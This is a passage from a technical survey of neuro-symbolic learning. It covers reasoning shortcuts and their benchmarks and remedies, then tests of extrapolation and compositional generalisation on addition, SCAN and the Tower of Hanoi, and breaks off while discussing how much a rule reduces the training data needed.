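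Requiring every digit to have a different value is not always enough. With the digits 0 to 3 and only the sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, eight readings still fit. A label for the digit 0 reduces these to two, and adding a label for the digit 1 leaves only the correct one. Takemura and colleagues prove that a designer needs at least log_r N labels to single out one of N readings, where r is the number of possible values. Here log₄ 8 = 1.5, so at least two labels are needed.

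Checking only for swaps of two values can miss shortcuts. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that each symbol is one higher than the one before, with 0 following 2. No swap of two values satisfies the rule, but raising all three by one does. Takemura and colleagues therefore give the rules to a solver, exclude the intended reading and use it to search for another that satisfies them. If the solver finds none, the task has no shortcuts in which no two symbols share a value. The check is coNP-complete, so it may take exponential time on large tasks.

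### Four causes and a guarantee

The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives a general formula for counting shortcuts. Let A be the set of functions α that the extractor is able to learn. Then

number of shortcuts = (number of α in A with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1,

where the 1 is the correct reading. The formula points to four causes:

- **Background knowledge.** With two bits, the rule Y = 2C₁ + C₂ gives each combination its own answer, so it allows no shortcuts. The rule Y = C₁ ∨ C₂ gives three combinations the same answer.
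- **Training data.** Each further combination in the data is another condition that α has to meet, as 0 + 2 is in MNIST-Half.
- **Loss.** A loss that depends only on the answer accepts every α in the count. Additional terms can penalise some of them.
- **Architecture.** Reading one image at a time makes A smaller. For XOR, it reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to one.

Replacing DeepProbLog with Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) does not remove any of the shortcuts counted here, because the main inference-layer designs give the same results whenever the concepts are certain. The choice of design can still affect which shortcuts training finds.

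The overview also states that if the count is zero, a system that fits unlimited training data perfectly must have learned the correct concepts. This result assumes that every image shows its concepts unambiguously and that the rules give exactly one answer for each combination of concepts. It also assumes that a system becomes less certain of its answer when it splits its confidence between combinations with different answers. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss, and fuzzy systems with suitable operators meet this last condition.

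With limited data, the guarantee is weaker. For tasks like full MNIST addition, where the same reader processes k images, the concept error is at most proportional to the k-th root of the answer error. With two images, a 1% error in the sums gives a bound proportional to 10%, so the concept error could be much larger than the answer error.

### What rsbench measures

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, turned these ideas into a set of benchmarks called rsbench:

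| Task | Input | What the system predicts |
|---|---|---|
| MNMath | Handwritten digits | The results of several equations |
| MNAdd-Half, MNAdd-EvenOdd | Two handwritten digits | Their sum, with only some pairs in training |
| MNLogic | Handwritten bits | Whether they satisfy a random formula |
| Kand-Logic | Pictures of coloured shapes | Whether they follow the same pattern |
| CLE4EVR | Scenes with solid objects | Whether two objects share colour and shape |
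| BDD-OIA | Dashcam photographs | Which of four driving actions are safe |
| SDD-OIA | Computer-generated traffic scenes | The same, with control over what each scene contains |

Most of the tasks have generators that let a designer choose which combinations appear in training and which appear only in the test. BDD-OIA has no generator, so Bortolotti and colleagues built SDD-OIA, a synthetic replacement with the same 21 concepts. It includes a ready-made test based on the emergency rule for ambulances.

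The main score for concepts is macro F1, the average of each concept's F1 score. Plain accuracy can mislead when a concept is rare. If 5% of images show a pedestrian, an extractor that never reports one is right 95% of the time, but its F1 for pedestrians is 0.

Concept collapse measures how much the extractor merges different concepts. It is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of values that occur in the test and p is the number that the extractor uses. In the first MNIST-Half shortcut, the extractor uses four of the five digits, so collapse is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. An extractor that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 has a collapse of zero, because it still uses both values. A confusion matrix, which shows how often the extractor reports each value for each true value, reveals both merged and swapped concepts.

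The suite also includes countrss, a program that counts shortcuts before training. It encodes α as a table of zeros and ones, writes the conditions from the training data as a propositional formula and passes the formula to a model counter. Each solution to the formula is one reading that fits the training data. For large tasks, countrss can use an approximate counter.

Its results for three bits are easy to reproduce by hand. A system can match the predicted bits to the true ones in six ways, and it can read each bit in four ways: correctly, flipped, always as 0, or always as 1. There are therefore 6 × 4³ = 384 candidate readings.

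| Training data | Fit the AND of three bits | Fit the XOR of three bits |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| Only 111 | 48 | 192 |
| One other combination | 336 | 192 |

With all the data, AND allows only the six orderings of the three bits. XOR also allows flipping any two bits, which gives four variants of each ordering, or 24 readings in total. One reading in each case is correct, so AND has five shortcuts and XOR has 23.

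Counting every shortcut separately can exaggerate the variety of mistakes, because many shortcuts are the same mistake with different names. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) proposes grouping shortcuts that differ only by a symmetry of the rules. It also finds that Takemura and colleagues' definition of symmetry gives wrong and unstable results on benchmarks that mix different kinds of attribute, such as shape and colour. It generalises the definition to handle these benchmarks.

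### Good answers from bad concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues tested five systems on three of the tasks, with ten runs each. The table gives the average F1 for answers and for concepts, where 1 is perfect:

| System | EvenOdd: answers | EvenOdd: concepts | Kand-Logic: answers | Kand-Logic: concepts | SDD-OIA: answers | SDD-OIA: concepts | SDD-OIA, emergency rule: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
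| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| LTN | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The problem is clearest on MNAdd-EvenOdd, where DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right but nearly all the digits wrong, and used only about half of the ten digits. On Kand-Logic, LTN had a collapse of zero and a concept F1 of only 0.35, which means it kept the concepts separate but mislabeled many of them.

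The other three rows need more caution. Like a neural-symbolic system, a concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, but it learns how to get from those concepts to the answer, usually as a weighted sum. It needs some concept labels for training, and here it received them for 20 to about 700 examples per task, which helps explain its better concept scores. The plain network and CLIP, an image model trained in advance on captioned pictures, do not output concepts, so the researchers had to look for them in the networks' internal values. They warn that their method can miss some.

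All five systems did worse under the emergency rule, but their concept scores did not predict how much worse. LTN's performance dropped less than DeepProbLog's, although its concept score was slightly lower, and CLIP's dropped least of all. An average over 21 concepts is a poor measure of the few that a new rule depends on, so a benchmark also needs to test systems directly on the new rule.

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, found the same pattern on MNIST-Half. DeepProbLog, LTN and the semantic loss all got at least 90% of sums right when the digit combinations had appeared in training, but they identified only about 43% of the digits correctly. On new combinations of the same digits, their accuracy on the sums was barely above zero. On the real photographs of BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog's F1 was 72% for actions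 and 34% for concepts.

The systems were also confident in their mistakes. Calibration error is the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy, so a system that is 90% confident and right 40% of the time has an error of 50 points. On MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog's calibration error was 2 points for answers and 69 for digits, so a user who checked only its confidence in the answers would miss the problem.

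These results come from small networks and CLIP, which dates from 2021. A large model trained on captioned images can probably tell a pedestrian from a traffic light before it is trained on any driving task. According to the overview, such training should help, but in recent studies it cites, vision-language models failed to recognise basic visual concepts.

### Remedies and their costs

The overview compares the known remedies by whether they removed all shortcuts in published tests. The table lists the main ones and leaves out tasks on which nobody has evaluated them:

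| Remedy | Removed all shortcuts | Did not | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | MNIST addition, Kandinsky patterns, CLEVR scenes | BDD-OIA | Annotation |
| A few labelled examples of each concept | MNIST addition, Kandinsky patterns, CLEVR scenes | BDD-OIA | Some annotation |
| Several tasks at once | MNIST addition | – | Labels for every task |
| Reconstruction | MNIST addition | – | A second network |
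| Entropy | – | BDD-OIA | Very little |
| Contrastive learning | – | – | Choosing suitable image changes |
| Separate processing of objects | – | Kandinsky patterns | Locating the objects |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. If a system reads one bit at a time, labelling a single 0 is enough to rule out the XOR swap. If it processes the whole input at once, labels for one combination may not affect how it reads the others. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, as in BDD-OIA, there are about two million combinations, too many to label by hand. A vision-language model could supply the labels cheaply, but its errors would enter the training data.

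A version that needs less labelling gives the system a few labelled examples as prototypes and has it match each image to the concept with the most similar prototype. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit. This approach works if the network represents images of the same concept similarly, which is more plausible for digits than for "obstacle on the road".

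**Several tasks at once.** Training on several tasks that share concepts adds conditions on α. Suppose a system that reads one digit at a time has only two training pairs, (4, 5) with the sum 9 and (3, 2) with the sum 5. It could read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right. This reading fails if the system also has to predict the product, because 3 × 6 is not 20. But sum and product both ignore the order of the digits, so a reader that swaps 2 with 3 still fits. The overview by Marconato and colleagues is therefore not quite right to state that the two tasks together leave only the correct reading. A third task, predicting whether the first digit is larger, rules out the remaining swaps. A counting program can check whether the chosen tasks complement each other.

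Editing the background knowledge needs no extra labels. For example, a designer could add the rule that a red and a green light never appear together, which makes red lights harder to confuse with pedestrians, who often appear alongside a green light. This option isn't available in MNIST addition, because any change to the rule would make it something other than addition.

**Reconstruction and contrastive learning.** A reconstruction loss requires a second network to redraw the image from the predicted concepts. The loss rises if the extractor labels both 2 and 5 as "4", because that label does not indicate which digit to draw. Swapping 2 and 5 leaves the loss unchanged, since the second network can learn to draw a 2 for "5". On a dashcam photograph, redrawing a pedestrian would also require separating the person from the background. Contrastive learning trains the extractor to give the same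 concepts to slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. It discourages merging concepts much as reconstruction does, and is easier to train. The alterations must not change the image's meaning, because a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9.

An entropy term encourages the extractor to use all concepts about equally often across a batch of images, which helps prevent extreme collapse. For example, Marra and colleagues describe a version of MNIST addition with three images, where the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. A system can satisfy this constraint by reading every image as 0, which an entropy term would penalise. But swapping the names of two concepts leaves the entropy unchanged, so the term does not penalise this error.

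### Systems that signal doubtful concepts

When no practical remedy removes every shortcut, a system can still assign lower confidence to the concepts affected. The bears method trains several extractors on the same task and adds a loss term that rewards each new extractor for differing from the previous ones. In the driving example, one extractor might label both pedestrians and red lights "pedestrian", while another might label both "red light", and both would still choose the right action. Averaging their outputs gives each of the two labels a probability of 0.5, whether the object is a pedestrian or a red light. Green lights keep a high probability because the extractors agree on them.

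On MNIST-Half, bears reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error for digits from 69 to 37 points but raised it for answers from 2 to 9. On BDD-OIA, it reduced the error for concepts from 84 to 58 points, which still left a good deal of false confidence. Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors, and five to ten were enough in these experiments. NeSyDM, a newer method, needs only one. It uses a diffusion model to fill in the concepts step by step, so it does not have to treat them as independent. According to the overview, NeSyDM equals or improves on bears in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

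Uncertainty also shows where labels would help most. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on a Kandinsky task with labels for ten red squares, then requested further labels for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With the bears method, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. Without it, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, no better than choosing objects at random, because the system's wrong concept predictions were also confident.

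### When the system also learns the rule

Concept bottleneck models and other systems that learn their own rules can get both the concepts and the rule wrong in ways that cancel out. The overview calls this a joint reasoning shortcut. Suppose the task is to say whether the sum of two digits is even (0) or odd (1). A model could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learn the rule c₁ − c₂. This is right for two even digits, two odd digits, and an odd digit followed by an even one. If the training data contain no even digit followed by an odd one, the model gets a perfect training score but would answer −1 instead of 1 for such a pair.

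Concept labels would correct the digits in this example, but in general they do not guarantee that the model learns the right rule. Label-free concept bottleneck models avoid this annotation by taking their concepts from a pre-trained vision-language model, but Marra and colleagues point out that they can inherit that model's conceptual errors.

Another way to test such a model is to correct its concepts by hand and see whether its answers improve. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) does this with generated images of robots, correcting one, three or all of the uncertain concepts. Most models became more accurate when the concepts were well chosen, but some became less accurate when a program had chosen the concepts. If correcting a concept makes the answers worse, the rest of the model may have been relying on that concept to represent something else.

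### Labels and scores a benchmark needs

A benchmark for distant supervision can withhold concept labels from training, but it needs them in the test set. Labelling the test set takes much less work, because a sample is enough. With 300 labelled images, the measured accuracy for a concept is within about six percentage points of the true value, at 95% confidence. The labels must not leak into training, even indirectly through the loss, as they did with SATNet. The test set should also contain combinations of concepts that the training data lack, and a second rule that uses the same concepts differently.

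Each score detects some mistakes and misses others:

| Score | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | Concepts that lead to wrong answers | Every shortcut, if the test resembles the training data |
| F1 for each concept | Merged and swapped concepts | A wrong learned rule |
| Concept collapse | Merged concepts | Swapped concepts |
| Accuracy under a second rule | Mix-ups that affect that rule | Mix-ups that do not |
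| Calibration of concepts | Unjustified confidence | Wrong concepts with suitably low confidence |

In tasks such as visual Sudoku, a solver can correct the network's misreadings, so a benchmark that measures the concepts after the solver can miss those errors. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) avoids this by scoring the network's own output, with macro F1 as the main measure.

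Designers should also publish the number of shortcuts the task allows. If there are none, as in full MNIST addition with a reader that processes one image at a time, near-perfect answers are good evidence that the system learned the correct concepts. If there are some, a system could reach high accuracy using any of them, and the benchmark tests whether a remedy works. The number of shortcuts depends on the architecture, so a leaderboard should not mix systems that read each object separately with systems that read the whole image. The leaderboard should also state how many concept labels each system used in training.

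Results for individual runs are more useful than an average, because different runs can learn different shortcuts. If half the runs read every digit correctly and half read none, the average accuracy is 50%, though no run scored near that. Comparing runs also helps when concept labels are too expensive to collect. If two runs give equally good answers but disagree about the concepts, at least one of them has the concepts wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are right, since all the runs may have learned the same shortcut.

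## Testing on larger and recombined inputs

A system that has learned the right symbols and the right rule should keep working on inputs that differ from its training data. Testing on such inputs is also one of the few ways to check a network whose rule nobody can read. But inputs can differ in several ways, and a system may handle one kind of difference and fail on another.

### Five kinds of extrapolation

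| What changes | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Larger values | Adding numbers from 500 to 1500 | Adding numbers up to 2500 |
| Longer inputs | Three-digit sums | Twenty-digit sums |
| More objects | Rearranging up to 12 blocks | Rearranging 50 blocks |
| New combinations of known parts | "jump" and "walk twice" | "jump twice" |
| Changed rules | Addition in base ten | Addition in base eight |

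Researchers use "extrapolation" for tests on both larger and recombined inputs, but Fujisawa and Kanai point out that the word has no precise general definition. For a single number, it means a value outside the range of the training examples. The meaning is less clear for two numbers. If every training sum adds two small numbers or two large ones, 12 + 9,000 is a new combination even though each number is within the training range.

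Some tests change two things at once. In one version of MNIST addition in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025), the test images contain more digits than the training images, including digits that never appear in training. A low score alone is not enough to tell which change caused it.

Changed rules mainly test the concepts, as the emergency rule for ambulances did. The other four kinds test whether the system has learned the rule.

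### Why examples never settle the rule

Because many rules fit any finite set of examples, how a learner extrapolates depends on its inductive bias. Suppose no training sum exceeds 3000. The rule "add the two numbers" fits the data, but so does "add the two numbers, and never answer more than 3000". More training examples with sums of 3000 or less cannot distinguish the two rules.

Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training* (2023), suggest the reasonable assumption that a pattern that holds across several different training settings will also hold in new ones. For example, a network trained on both two-digit and three-digit sums can't rely on a trick that works for only one length, but it can use column addition. Designers who want to test longer inputs should therefore include at least two lengths in training. DeepProbLog needs no such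 assumption about addition because an engineer supplies the rule. Fujisawa and Kanai add that people rarely learn from examples alone, since a teacher usually explains the task as well.

### The addition experiment of 2022

Fujisawa and Kanai trained three small networks on 40,000 pairs of numbers from 500 to 1500. They tested them on 50,000 pairs from 0 to 2500, leaving out the square in which both numbers lie in the training range. For validation, they used 5,000 more pairs from inside that square. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the averages of ten runs:

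| Network | Validation (inside the range) | Test (outside the range) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, a plain layered network | 6.9% | 1.0% |
| Seq2seq, a recurrent network that writes the answer symbol by symbol | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Transformer | 86.0% | 13.5% |

The Seq2seq network adds accurately on the validation set but fails on test inputs outside the training square.

The transformer answered correctly only when the sum was between 1000 and 3000, the same range as the training answers. About half of the test pairs have sums in that range, and the transformer got only about a quarter of those right. Fujisawa and Kanai argue that it was limited to this range because predicting a number outside it never reduced the loss in training. For example, no training answer began with a 4, so nothing in training taught the network to write a 4 first. The test is therefore strict, even though none of its numbers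 have more digits than those in training.

Many of the wrong answers were off by exactly 1 in one or more columns, as happens when someone forgets a carry or adds one that isn't needed. For 1700 + 600, forgetting the carry gives 1300 instead of 2300. Other answers lacked their last digit because the network ended the number too early, giving 230 instead of 2300.

Fujisawa and Kanai also gave 100,000 sums of numbers with up to 100 digits to GPT-NeoX, a language model with 20 billion parameters. It got 650 right. In 66,531 cases the response contained something other than digits, so the score partly measures a failure to answer in the expected form. About 2% of the purely numerical answers were correct. The errors became large at about 20 digits, which is also the length of the longest answers in a set of arithmetic exercises in the model's training data.

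### Longer sums since 2022

Some researchers change how a transformer represents position. Column addition requires matching units with units and tens with tens, but a digit's distance from the start of a number does not indicate its column. Fujisawa and Kanai cite a 2021 study in which Nogueira and colleagues marked each digit with its place value, and a transformer could then add numbers longer than those in its training data. *Position as Probability* (2025) cites several later methods, such as position coupling, which gives the same position to digits that belong in the same column. These methods leave the network less to learn, as do other designs tailored to addition.

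Another approach is to have the model write out each column before it gives the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model this way. The three versions got 97.7% to 99.6% of two-digit sums right, but fewer at four and six digits. Accuracy also depended on carrying. It was highest, at 96.8% to 100%, on problems where a carry ran through every column, and lowest, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on problems that only looked as if they had a long carry. A test made up only of sums like 999,999 + 1 would therefore overstate the model's accuracy.

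*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on adding numbers of every length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt asked for only the answer. Without tools, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so how they failed is more informative now than their exact scores.

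Two kinds of addition mistake accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In a misalignment, the model shifts one number sideways, for example adding 123,456 to 5,555,550 instead of 555,555. In a close-carry error, it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its software splits numbers into groups of three digits and other lengths leave a shorter group at the end.

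Close carries occur in about 20% of columns, and some models' mistakes on them seemed to be independent of one another. If a model errs on each close carry with probability p, it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 100-digit sum has about 20 close carries, so a model with p = 1% gets the sum right about 82% of the time. Accuracy can therefore fall steadily with length even if the model follows the correct procedure.

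Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors fitted their data poorly. They propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs the other symbols in its input, add up until they cross a threshold. For a task of length c, their formula for accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where γ is the incomplete gamma function, Γ the ordinary one, r a noise rate, and q roughly the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. With q = 2 this simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The next table compares it with independent errors, using illustrative values that make the two agree at 100 digits:

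| Digits | Independent errors (p = 0.46% per digit) | Accumulating errors (r = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

As tasks get longer, accumulating errors produce a plateau in accuracy followed by a steep drop, which is easily mistaken for a limit on reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues inferred such a limit in 2025 from models' results on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Raju and Netrapalli gave three models an explicit algorithm for the puzzle, and accuracy still collapsed on long sequences of moves. The formula fitted this collapse and most of the results on seven other tasks. This is good evidence that the collapse was not caused by a failure to find the method, though a curve with two adjustable numbers could also fit other causes.

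The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It fit the results when the prompt made the model follow one fixed algorithm, so without that prompt the model may switch methods depending on input length. Prompts can also improve accuracy. Writing 7869 as 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 labels each digit with its column, much like Nogueira's markers. With a prompt that used this notation, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied better than Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

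Tools can prevent most of these errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better in Bie and colleagues' test when it could run code, usually a short Python script. It still made mistakes when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. A tool is the right solution for a user who needs a correct sum, but a test that allows tools does not show whether the network has learned addition.

### One rule for any number of objects

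Neural Logic Machines avoid the problem of position by applying the same small network to every object. *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) explains the design with the blocks world, in which an agent moves blocks one at a time until they match a target arrangement. A block can move only if nothing is on top of it.

The machine stores a property such as "x is the ground" as a list with one number between 0 and 1 per object, and a relation such as "y is on x" as a table with one number per pair. To work out whether x can move, it takes three steps:

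1. It finds the largest value of "y is on x" over all y. This is a fuzzy version of "there is something on x".
2. A small network combines that value with "x is the ground".
3. The result is the value of "x can move", which the next layer can use to derive further properties and relations.

Training adjusts the weights until the machine computes something equivalent to this rule, so nobody has to write it. Step 1 works for any number of objects, and step 2 uses the same weights for every object, so a machine trained on 12 blocks can run on 50 unchanged. This design assumes that rules treat all objects alike.

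| Task | Training size | Test size | Neural Logic Machine | Memory network | Successful training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a sister? | 20 people | 100 people | 100% | 59.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Sorting | 4–10 numbers | 50 numbers | 100% | 90% | 10 of 10 |
| Finding a path | 3–12 points | 50 points | 100% | 12% | 6 of 10 |
| Blocks world | 2–12 blocks | 50 blocks | 100% | 0% | 4 of 10 |

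The memory network is a purely neural system that looks up facts in a store. Dong and colleagues also ran one trained blocks-world machine on 100,000 test cases without a failure. But the last column shows that many training runs never passed the final exam on small cases. For recognising a maternal great-uncle, only two in ten did. The perfect scores come from successful runs, so an engineer should not expect them from a single attempt.

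Two features of the test made the transfer easier. The input was already symbolic, so the machine never had to recognise a block. Some tasks also grew in only one respect. In path-finding, the number of points rose to 50, but the start and goal were always four steps apart, and training had included distances of up to five. The number of layers limits how many steps of deduction the machine can make, so longer chains of reasoning would be a different and harder test.

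### Learning digits and rules, then adding longer numbers

Liu and colleagues trained perception and rules together. Their system, NTOC, represents its rules as a logic circuit that at first permits every combination of digits and answers. It then alternates between removing combinations inconsistent with the data and training the image network with the remaining rules.

For addition, NTOC trained on three-digit numbers made of MNIST images, after 100 images for pre-training the digit reader. It was not given the rules of addition. But all the systems received the columns one at a time, starting with the units, and NTOC had extra variables for passing information, such as a carry, to the next column. The table shows how often the whole sum was correct on new images. The last column gives the accuracy per image that would produce these scores if misread digits were the only cause of error:

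| System | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | Implied accuracy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTOC | 91.2% | 82.9% | 68.6% | 99.1%, 99.1%, 99.1% |
| DNC, a network with a writable memory | 87.6% | 74.8% | 57.1% | 98.7%, 98.6%, 98.6% |
| LSTM | 81.6% | 61.1% | 35.1% | 98.0%, 97.6%, 97.4% |
| DeepProbLog, given the rules | 89.7% | 80.9% | Timed out | 98.9%, 98.9% |

NTOC's implied accuracy is the same at every length, as expected if it adds correctly and misreads about one digit in 110. With digit images from the training set, its score on 20-digit numbers rose to 91.9%, and Liu and colleagues also identify misread images as the main source of error. But the DNC's rate is almost as steady, although it has no symbolic part. Every system received one column at a time, which probably accounts for much of how well each handled longer numbers.

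On the Tower of Hanoi, the systems had to predict the best next moves from a picture. The best moves depend only on the relative sizes of the top disks, so a system that compares just the top disks can handle a puzzle of any size.

| System | More disks (5 to 7 or 9) | Longer sequences of moves (3 to 5) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTOC | 86.1% | 94.8% | 84.3% |
| DNC | 66.7% | 94.6% | 65.4% |
| LSTM | 79.3% | 91.1% | 73.6% |
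| DeepProbLog, given the rules | 89.0% | 96.7% | 88.4% |

A benchmark with only the middle test would have rated NTOC and the DNC as equals.

*Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022) reports a stronger result on parity, using a method that also learns symbols and rules together. The system trained on sequences of four images and reached 98.7% on sequences of 20. It had learned the XOR function perfectly, so the remaining errors must come from reading the images.

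### Recombining familiar parts

SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, tests systems on new combinations. A system translates commands into actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. The benchmark splits the same commands into training and test sets in several ways. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) describes a random split, one that keeps the longest outputs for the test set, and one in which a word such as "jump" appears in training almost only by itself, so that "jump twice" is new.

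According to *CompoST* (2025), the early recurrent networks succeeded only when the test commands closely resembled those in training. Later methods improved results on particular splits between training and test data. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) found large gains on the splits that test new uses of "jump" and "around right" after marking recurring phrases as units in the data. Such gains may not carry over to other splits. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that the GECA method scored 82% on those two splits but less than 52% on a third, where the combinations in the training and test sets differ as much as possible.

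Longer outputs have also remained difficult. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding correct outputs worked better than training on example answers, but accuracy under both methods fell as outputs grew beyond 24 to 26 actions. By contrast, MIRAGE, a system trained on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN's examples, reached 99.59% on SCAN, according to *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025). Ordinary transformers trained on SCAN still failed on longer outputs and new sentence patterns.

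Lake and Baroni had used similar practice in 2023, training a network on thousands of small invented languages. For each new language, the network received a few examples and had to translate further phrases without changing its weights. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained such a transformer and got 95.2% on the original benchmark. They found that 178 of the benchmark's 200 test languages used a set of rule forms that had already occurred together in training, and only one contained a new form.

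Their own tests changed one property at a time. As phrases grew from two to eight symbols, all within the training range, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%. At nine symbols it fell to 16.3%, even when the answer was short. The transformer almost never produced more than eight symbols, much as the 2022 transformer never got a sum above 3000 right. It scored zero on a new kind of rule that outputs one of its inputs. It could also answer both parts of a two-rule chain correctly but fail when it had to combine them.

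The transformer could repeat the examples it had been given at those lengths at least 99% of the time, so trouble reading or writing long phrases does not explain its failures within the training range. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that it recombines familiar structures but has not learned rules in general. This result applies to one training method and is not direct evidence about MIRAGE, but MIRAGE should be given the same tests.

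Logic puzzles allow similar tests of longer reasoning. *ClassicLogic* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) defines advanced Sudoku strategies as combinations of simpler ones. It distinguishes between recognising handwritten digits, combining cell values with constraints, and chaining simple strategies into longer ones. A designer could train a system on two simple strategies separately and reserve for the test the puzzles that need both.

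### A test protocol

For a network that learns addition from examples, a reasonable protocol would be:

1. Train on several lengths, say 1 to 10 digits, and choose all settings using a validation set from the same range. If engineers tune the system on longer sums, those lengths are no longer a test of extrapolation.
2. Hold out some combinations inside the range. For example, 7 + 8 could appear in every column except the tens.
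3. Test every length up to 100. A test at only 30, 60 and 90 digits would have caught GPT-5 at its best. With 100 sums per length, the measured accuracy can be off by about ten percentage points, and with 1,000 by about three.
4. Include controls of the same length, such as copying a number, adding without carries, and adding digits that only suggest a long carry. If the input consists of images, also run the test with the correct digits supplied.
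5. Plot every training run as a separate line, with the number of digits on the horizontal axis and a mark where the training range ends.

Accuracy on whole answers will usually fall as inputs get longer, so the plot should also show accuracy per step, a^(1/n), where a is the share of correct answers and n is the number of steps. For digit images, n is the number of images, as in the table for NTOC.

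| Beyond the training range | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Whole answers drop to almost zero at once | The system has learned the range along with the rule |
| Accuracy per step falls gradually | Errors accumulate, or the procedure only approximates the rule |
| Accuracy per step stays constant | The system repeats one procedure, with occasional slips |
| Every answer is correct | The system has learned the rule, at least up to the lengths tested |

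Nobody outside a language model's developer knows where its training range ends, so any mark for that point on the plot is a guess unless the test designer invents new symbols or rules.

The best behavioural evidence that a system has learned the rule is that, in nearly every run, its accuracy per step stays the same on inputs longer than those in training and on held-out combinations. Even then, the system could have learned a limit, such as never answering more than 3000, that takes effect just beyond the longest test. Only an explicit rule can settle the matter, because a person or a solver can check it for inputs of every length.

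## Measuring how much is learned from few examples

Data-efficiency tests shrink the training set and keep the test the same, unlike extrapolation tests, which make the test harder without changing the training data. The results are easy to misread, since a system can need few examples either because it learns well or because its designers have already built most of the answer into it.

### Two meanings of small data

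Hitzler and colleagues say "small data" can mean either few training examples or little variety in the data for the size of the problem, as measured by a statistic such as entropy. Collecting more data of the same kind helps only with the first problem. A set of 30,000 handwritten sums that use only the digits 0 and 1 is small in the second sense, because it can't teach a network what a 7 looks like. Clinical trials have a similar gap when they enrol too narrow a group of patients to reveal rare complications.

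Accuracy and F1 do not account for the size of the training set, so they cannot show which of two systems needed fewer examples to learn a task. Hitzler and colleagues therefore call for measures of sample efficiency, the number of examples a system needs to reach a given performance.

### How a rule replaces examples

MNIST addition shows how much a rule helps if we remove the handwriting recognition. Suppose a learner can already tell the ten digit shapes apart but does not know what they mean. Without a rule, each example teaches it the sum for only one pair of shapes, so it must learn all 100 ordered pairs separately, each with 19 possible sums. If the pairs are drawn at random, the learner will have seen about 90% of them after 230 examples and 99% after 460.

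If the learner knows that the label is the sum of two digits, it only has to learn which number each shape represents. Ten examples are enough, each pairing a different digit with itself, because the digit is half the sum. A partial rule helps less. If the learner knows only that the order of the digits doesn't matter, it still has to learn the labels for 55 pairs, down from 100 ordered pairs.

Rules can also make up for a lack of variety in the training examples. A system given the rules of addition can add 9 and 9 without having seen that pair, as long as it has learned to recognize a 9 from other sums. But if the system strictly enforces a wrong rule, more data will not correct it.

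### Learning curves for digit sums

In 2019 DeepProbLog's developers compared it with a plain convolutional network, which did not have the rule of addition, at three training set sizes. The table gives the percentage of correct sums. Adding two two-digit numbers takes four images, compared with two for one-digit numbers, so the same number of images makes half as many training examples.
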